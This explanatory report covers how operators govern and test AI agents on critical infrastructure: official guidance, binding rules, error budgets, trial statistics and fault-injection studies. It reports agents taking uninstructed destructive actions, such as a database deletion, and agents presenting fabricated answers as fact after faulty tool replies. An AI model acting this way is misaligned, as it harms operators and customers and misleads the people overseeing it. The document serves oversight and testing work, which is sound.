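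In the same guidance, the agencies nevertheless recommend human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The two recommendations are consistent if approval is meant as a second barrier, since the agencies also warn that agents approved for low-risk tasks must not be able to move into riskier ones on their own. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring the consent of several agents as well as a person. The extra agents may add little if they use the same model or data.

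*Careful Adoption* contains the most detailed advice on tools:

- Operators should restrict agents to a list of approved tools and versions, and check regularly that these are still secure.
- Suppliers should describe tools in a standard format without persuasive wording, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.
- Operators should check what tools return, since a reply can contain harmful instructions.
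- People should review any request to delete logs before it takes effect.
- In uncertain situations, agents should stop and refer the matter to a person by default.

The third document, published on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, lists ten practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. Its title refers to "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples include the unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, the devices that move valves and switches. An action caused by an attacker's hidden text counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.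 The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify as a control incident, because nobody had asked for it.

The October practices are the most specific about stopping and restarting. The agencies recommend shutting down the affected agent's work automatically, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the affected agent reached. They also want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before a restart, operators should rebuild the system from verified versions, including its tool configuration, and check that the shutdown mechanism works. They should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Investigators need records of the tool calls that the system rejected as well as those it carried out.

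The agencies wrote these practices mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers." In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the listed layers of monitoring leave out the tokens and accounts that a deployed agent acts through. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection fits the PocketOS case. The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so they could still matter in court.

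### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its supplier must manage its risks, document it, make it record events automatically, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The supplier must also design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

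The Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't require them to approve each action. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

Many infrastructure agents may fall outside these rules. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need to function. They give water pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that decides when to shut down an overheating plant would probably count as a safety component, while one that repairs a booking service probably would not.

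In the North American power sector, binding rules already limit what an agent may do, although regulators wrote them for people and conventional software. The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require certified operators in the control-room jobs that run the grid in real time. Control centres must also have a backup that can take over within two hours, and must test it every year. For the more important control systems, someone has to authorise changes to the installed software. These standards don't forbid automatic control, which has adjusted the output of power stations for decades. But a utility could not leave the certified operators' jobs to an agent, and an agent that updated control software without authorisation would put the utility in breach.

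US nuclear rules are stricter. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power or reactivity. Other equipment that could affect power or reactivity may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Automatic protection systems can still shut a reactor down, because the regulator has approved them as part of the plant's design. A language model can't hold an operator's licence, so connecting one to a write tool for the controls would need a rule change or specific approval. The commission has been rewriting its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, so a plant would need to check the current wording before relying on either route.

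## How can an operator show that an agent is reliable enough for a given tool?

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for an agent, so operators have to choose one and show that the agent stays below it. Site reliability engineers already do this for ordinary software services.

### Error budgets

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for how well a service works over a set period, from its users' point of view. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. For 99.9% availability over 30 days, it is

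$$(1 - 0.999) \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, compare an error budget to a household budget, which a family may spend but not exceed. Google's *Availability Table* shows that a 99% target allows 7.2 hours of downtime a month. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually counts requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% target may fail 1,000 of them.

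An error budget is useful because it triggers a decision. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that has exceeded its budget stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to investigate it and fix its root cause. Thurgood reports that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a pause removes the largest source of failure.

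An operator can suspend an agent's write tools in the same way, but it is fairer to count only the failures that the agent caused. Otherwise, the agent would lose its tools just when a fault elsewhere made its repairs most useful. Thurgood's policy makes a similar exception for outages that start in another team's service.

### A separate budget for harm

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes a month and 99.9% of them succeed. The two failures might be restarts that did not help, or one might be the deletion of the booking database. The success rate is the same in both cases, so the operator also needs budgets that depend on the harm done. The numbers below are invented for this agent.

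| Kind of failure | Example | Monthly budget | When the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task fails without harm | A restart doesn't cure the fault | 40 | Engineers look for a common cause |
| Harm that someone can reverse | The agent restarts the wrong service | 2 | Every write needs approval again |
| Harm that nobody can reverse | The agent deletes the only copy of customer records | 0 | The agent loses its write tools until an investigation ends |

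A budget of zero for irreversible harm means that a single case is enough to stop the agent, not that the operator expects no such case to happen.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, kept safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare, severe failures. Their separate safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

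with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Even this score is an average. An agent that commits the most severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. An operator therefore has to count severe violations separately.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes an error budget for the quality of an agent's decisions, with the agent gaining or losing autonomy as the remaining budget changes. But some harm takes weeks to appear. If an agent has been corrupting old records, its budget looks unspent until someone opens those records.

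### Many steps and repeated attempts

A small error rate per step adds up over a long job, just as it does over a saga's compensations. If 68 independent steps each succeed 99% of the time, the chance that they all succeed is

$$0.99^{68} \approx 0.505,$$

so about half of the jobs contain at least one error.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors occur independently and that any error ruins the job. But agents often correct their own mistakes. An agent that corrects four out of five of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.8% per step and completes about 87% of the jobs. Errors also tend to cluster, since one wrong diagnosis can spoil the next twenty steps. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more jobs free of errors. The calculation therefore illustrates the risk of long jobs, but an operator should measure success over whole jobs.

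An agent that succeeds once may still fail the next time it does the same task. A measure called pass^k is the probability that all of $k$ attempts succeed. If the agent passes task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and the attempts are independent, its average over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

Suppose one agent always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but their pass^3, the chance of passing a task on all three attempts, is 50% for the first and 12.5% for the second. The first agent is much easier to use because the operator can limit it to the tasks it always passes.

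Real agents fall in between. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) cites an earlier test in which customer-service agents with a 60% success rate on one attempt could fall to 25% over several. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra had a 41% chance of passing the same task three times in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard, that chance would have been at most 27%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

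Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which rises with every extra attempt. This measure suits work such as writing code, where someone can discard the failures. But failed attempts also change a live system, so pass@k makes an agent operating one look safer than it is.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent has made no harmful change in $n$ independent trials. If its true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

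$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the rate of harm is at most one in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 trials without harm. If one trial does harm, the requirement rises to about 4,750. At Incident-Arena's average cost of $1.46 to $3.38 a trial, 3,000 trials would cost about $4,400 to $10,100, which a large operator can easily afford. Finding 3,000 independent trials is harder. Repeating 20 tasks 150 times each gives good evidence about those tasks but little about others. Even if the agent passes every trial, it could still fail on up to 14% of the kinds of task from which the operator drew the 20.

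The operator also has to fix the target in advance. An agent that does harm in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an incident. If the operator adjusts the prompt and starts again after each failed series, the chance that at least one of five series is free of incidents rises to 22%, even if the adjustments don't make the agent any safer.

How low the rate must be depends on what the tool can do. If the agent uses a tool $N$ times a year, a wrong use costs at most $d$, and the operator accepts an expected loss of $L$ a year, then

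$$p \le \frac{L}{N d}, \qquad n \approx \frac{3 N d}{L}.$$

Suppose an agent restarts services 1,000 times a year, a wrong restart costs at most €500, and the operator accepts a loss of €5,000 a year. The agent may then get one restart in 100 wrong, and 300 trials without an error can show that it meets this limit. If each wrong restart could instead cost €1 million, the operator would need 600,000 trials without an error. Limiting the tool so that a wrong restart costs at most €500 brings the number back to 300, so built-in limits reduce the evidence an operator needs as well as the damage.

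### Why a safety function should not depend on the agent

Industrial engineers have long set numerical limits for equipment that prevents accidents. A safety function detects a dangerous condition and brings the plant to a safe state, for example by shutting off the fuel when the pressure in a boiler is too high. The standard IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The equipment maker PR electronics lists the limits below, and the last two columns apply the rule of $3/n$ to them.

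| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous or frequent use | Clean demands needed | Clean operating time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

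An agent might be able to meet the limits per demand, at least at the lower levels. But the engineering company ABB describes proving that a function meets its level as "far more than a quantitative exercise". The IEC, which publishes the standard, says safety integrity covers systematic failures, such as software faults, as well as random hardware failures. Engineers look for systematic failures by reviewing the design and its development, but no such review can yet confirm that a language model will always shut off the fuel.

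The need for independence is an even stronger reason to keep the agent out of the safety function. Suppose an agent that controls a boiler lets the pressure rise dangerously once a year. If a separate SIL 2 function shuts off the fuel and fails at most once in 100 demands, the boiler is left in danger at most about once a century. But if the agent also decides when to shut off the fuel, one false reading could make it both let the pressure rise and leave the fuel on, so the boiler could be left in danger every year.

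A careless agent that keeps triggering a protective function can also weaken the case for relying on that function, even if it works every time. Pepperl+Fuchs, another equipment maker, gives failure limits per demand for functions that have to act at most once a year. If an agent triggers a shutdown every week, engineers have to assess the shutdown function against the hourly limits instead. Operators should therefore count how often the agent causes protection to act.

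### Testing agents with faulty tools

Ordinary tests are mostly run with working tools. Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, and for an agent the simplest method is to put a program between the agent and its tools to alter the tools' replies. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes such a program. The program records a normal run, then repeats the task with one reply changed, for example to a timeout or an old value. Calls that match the recording get the recorded replies, so any difference between the runs comes from the changed reply. The developer can then add a fix and repeat the same fault. The program contacts the real tools during the recording and whenever the agent later makes a call that isn't in the recording, so developers should run it on read-only tools or an isolated copy of the system.

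Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4 Pro, passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with errors such as timeouts, refusals and renamed fields, but only 48% of those in which a tool returned bad data without an error. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, but the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three agents reported it as current, although the tool's reply included the year. An agent on a power grid could make the same mistake with an hour-old reading of the load.

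Other studies also found that recent agents handle visible errors well. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on research tasks and airline customer service, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well with faults as without them. In Gupta's test with older models, agents passed 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but bases this on a difference of four episodes.

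Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found much worse results with harder faults. They gave four agents 30 tasks on real files and databases and caused nine kinds of fault, many of which persisted when the agent retried. Across 2,100 runs, the agents' rates of correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26% of their runs.

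The kind of fault affected the rate of false answers more than the model did. Runs ended in a false answer 38% of the time when a tool returned only part of the data, but only 15% of the time when the operating system refused access. After a refusal, the agent said that it had no result in 78% of runs. In one run with partial data, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total instead of the correct 48,750. Agents seldom requested such data again, because nothing in the reply looked wrong. None of the four agents used a leading model, but even the best, which used DeepSeek-V4, gave a false answer in 27% of its runs with partial data.

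Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger model to supervise the agents, along with code that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. This reduced false answers from 17% to 11% of all runs. But a check that adds up the same incomplete rows also gets 32,000. A better tool would return the total row count alongside the data, or an error when it can't return every row.

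A write tool can also report success when nothing has changed. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced this fault into flight reservations, put false values in the replies of read tools, and tested whether agents saw contrary evidence before using the false information. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and saw contrary evidence at some point, but it saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of them. An operator who looked only at the final mistake might conclude that the agent had ignored the evidence in all 44 runs. In the other 27, the agent had not yet seen it, and a tool that rereads the record before reporting success would be a better remedy for those runs than a more careful model.

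### What a fault test can't establish

A fix may work only because of how the test injects the fault. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, it passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three, but it did no better on old data. With retries, it also passed all ten permission-error scenarios, probably because the test program altered only one reply, so the second call went through. A real service would normally refuse again. Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed fix applies to one fault in one scenario and does not certify the agent.

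Recovering from more errors doesn't always mean completing more tasks. Sigdel and Baral (2026) released *ToolMisuseBench*, a set of 6,800 tasks with fixed limits on steps, calls and retries, and tested three simple rule-based programs that use no language model. Two of the programs recovered from about half of the timeouts and half of the changes to a tool's interface, while the third recovered from none, yet each completed 25% of the tasks. All three failed every task with a rate limit or an authorisation fault, so the results don't show whether a good agent could complete those.

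Tests should vary the wording of the request as well as the faults. Gupta swapped in synonyms, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections, which reduced successes from 155 to 141 out of 160. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording still affected many recent models, though real tool errors hardly did.

They also ran every task five times and measured consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

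where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent passed task $t$. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, and one that it passes half the time counts as 0. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Over two years of new models, consistency improved little and overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the best available, and both sets of tasks come from outside infrastructure.

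Errors in the test can affect the results too. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 had wrong answers or unclear instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, almost every agent appeared more accurate and better at judging its own chance of success.

### From recorded incidents to narrow autonomy

An agent that has passed these tests still has to work with the operator's own systems. Operators can introduce it in stages, consistent with official advice to begin with low-risk tasks. The thresholds in this example are invented. 300 cases without harm suggest that the rate of harm is no more than about 1%.

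| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving up | Reasons for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes repairs for recorded incidents, without live access | No harmful proposal in 300 different incidents | |
| Shadow running | Reads live data, but its write calls are only dry runs | No harmful proposal in 300 further alarms, including false ones | A new kind of fault that it misjudges |
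| Approved writes | Makes real changes after an engineer approves them | 300 changes without harm; reviewers catch the wrong proposals that the operator plants | A harmful change, or a reviewer who approves a planted one |
| Narrow autonomy | Makes one kind of change alone, within caps | | A spent harm budget, a failed monitor or a new version of the agent |

Each stage can reveal problems that the one before it can't. A recording contains only the readings that someone requested at the time, so an agent tested on it can't get any others. Shadow running removes this limit, but an engineer carries out a different repair from the one the agent proposes, so nobody learns whether the agent's would have worked. Approved writes do have real effects, but the engineer may be stopping mistakes that the agent would make alone. The operator must therefore count proposals the engineer refused as failures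 when deciding whether to remove the approval step.

Google uses a version of this process. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the company's AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts on production systems. Every night an automated test runs Google's agents on recent real incidents, and Google uses the results to help decide whether a new version may go live. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including the program and version to restore, so "roll back" alone is not enough. AI Operator needs approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents.

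A separate control program carries out the agent's changes. It first performs a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident. If the risk seems unusually high, it sends the request to an engineer, even if the agent normally acts alone. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' actions or withdraws their autonomy everywhere. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they give no rate of wrong or harmful actions, so outsiders can't judge how well the design works.

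Showing that an agent is reliable enough to work with less oversight can take a long time. An agent that restarts services 20 times a week needs 15 weeks to reach 300 restarts and almost three years to reach 3,000. Replays and fault injection can supply many more trials, but only for situations that someone has recorded or imagined. For rarely used tools, such as one that moves a database to another region, an operator may never collect enough live evidence to justify removing the approval step.

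### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and harness. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, points out that changing the prompt, the model or an interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. The operator should therefore record the whole combination as one version and, where the supplier allows it, lock the exact model so it can't change unannounced.

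A new version of an agent can have a higher average score and still fail tasks that the old version passed. If the old version passes 170 of 200 test tasks and the new one passes 176, the new one might have fixed 16 failures and introduced ten. Engineers should run those ten tasks several more times, since some will have failed by chance, and check whether any of the real failures are harmful. The operator also needs a fixed set of tasks to compare versions and a set of recent incidents, because the systems change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason, even if nobody has changed the agent.

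The 3,000 clean trials of an old model don't count towards the bound for a new one, but tests of the tool's limits remain valid as long as its code and settings stay the same. So operators who expect to replace the model every few months have a reason to put as much protection as possible into the tools. They can also test that protection without a live model, as Xu did with recorded responses.

An update can also arrive while an agent is halfway through a repair. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic handled updates to a research system made of several agents. Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one, so that work in progress could continue. On infrastructure, the operator also has to prevent the two versions from changing the same service at once.

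### Events that no trial contains

Some dangerous situations are so rare that a trial will probably miss them. An event that happens once every ten years on average has about a 5% chance of occurring during a six-month trial. The rule of $3/n$ doesn't help, because it assumes that the tested episodes come from the same mix of situations as future work. Gupta suggests that testing for rare failures may take more than 10,000 episodes, but even a million ordinary days might not include a particular dangerous fault.

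Fault injection can create some of these events, but only those someone has thought of. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, while the worst outages often combine several. Operators can combine faults that share a cause, such as a network failure that delays the agent's requests, stops the alarms and cuts off the backup system. They can also use a digital twin to rehearse past disasters from other companies.

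Agents that share a model may all misjudge the same unfamiliar event, so using many of them doesn't spread the risk. Telukunta and colleagues cite research on the risk of such correlated failures. An operator with 50 identical agents could see 50 wrong actions within minutes unless the tool's caps apply to all the agents combined.

For events that nobody can foresee, testing the tools is more useful than testing the agent. On an isolated copy of the system, engineers can replace the model with a program that sends the most damaging calls the agent's credentials allow, in the worst order and at the highest permitted rate. If these calls can destroy data beyond recovery or push equipment past its limits, the operator has to restrict the tools further, even if the agent performed well in its trials.
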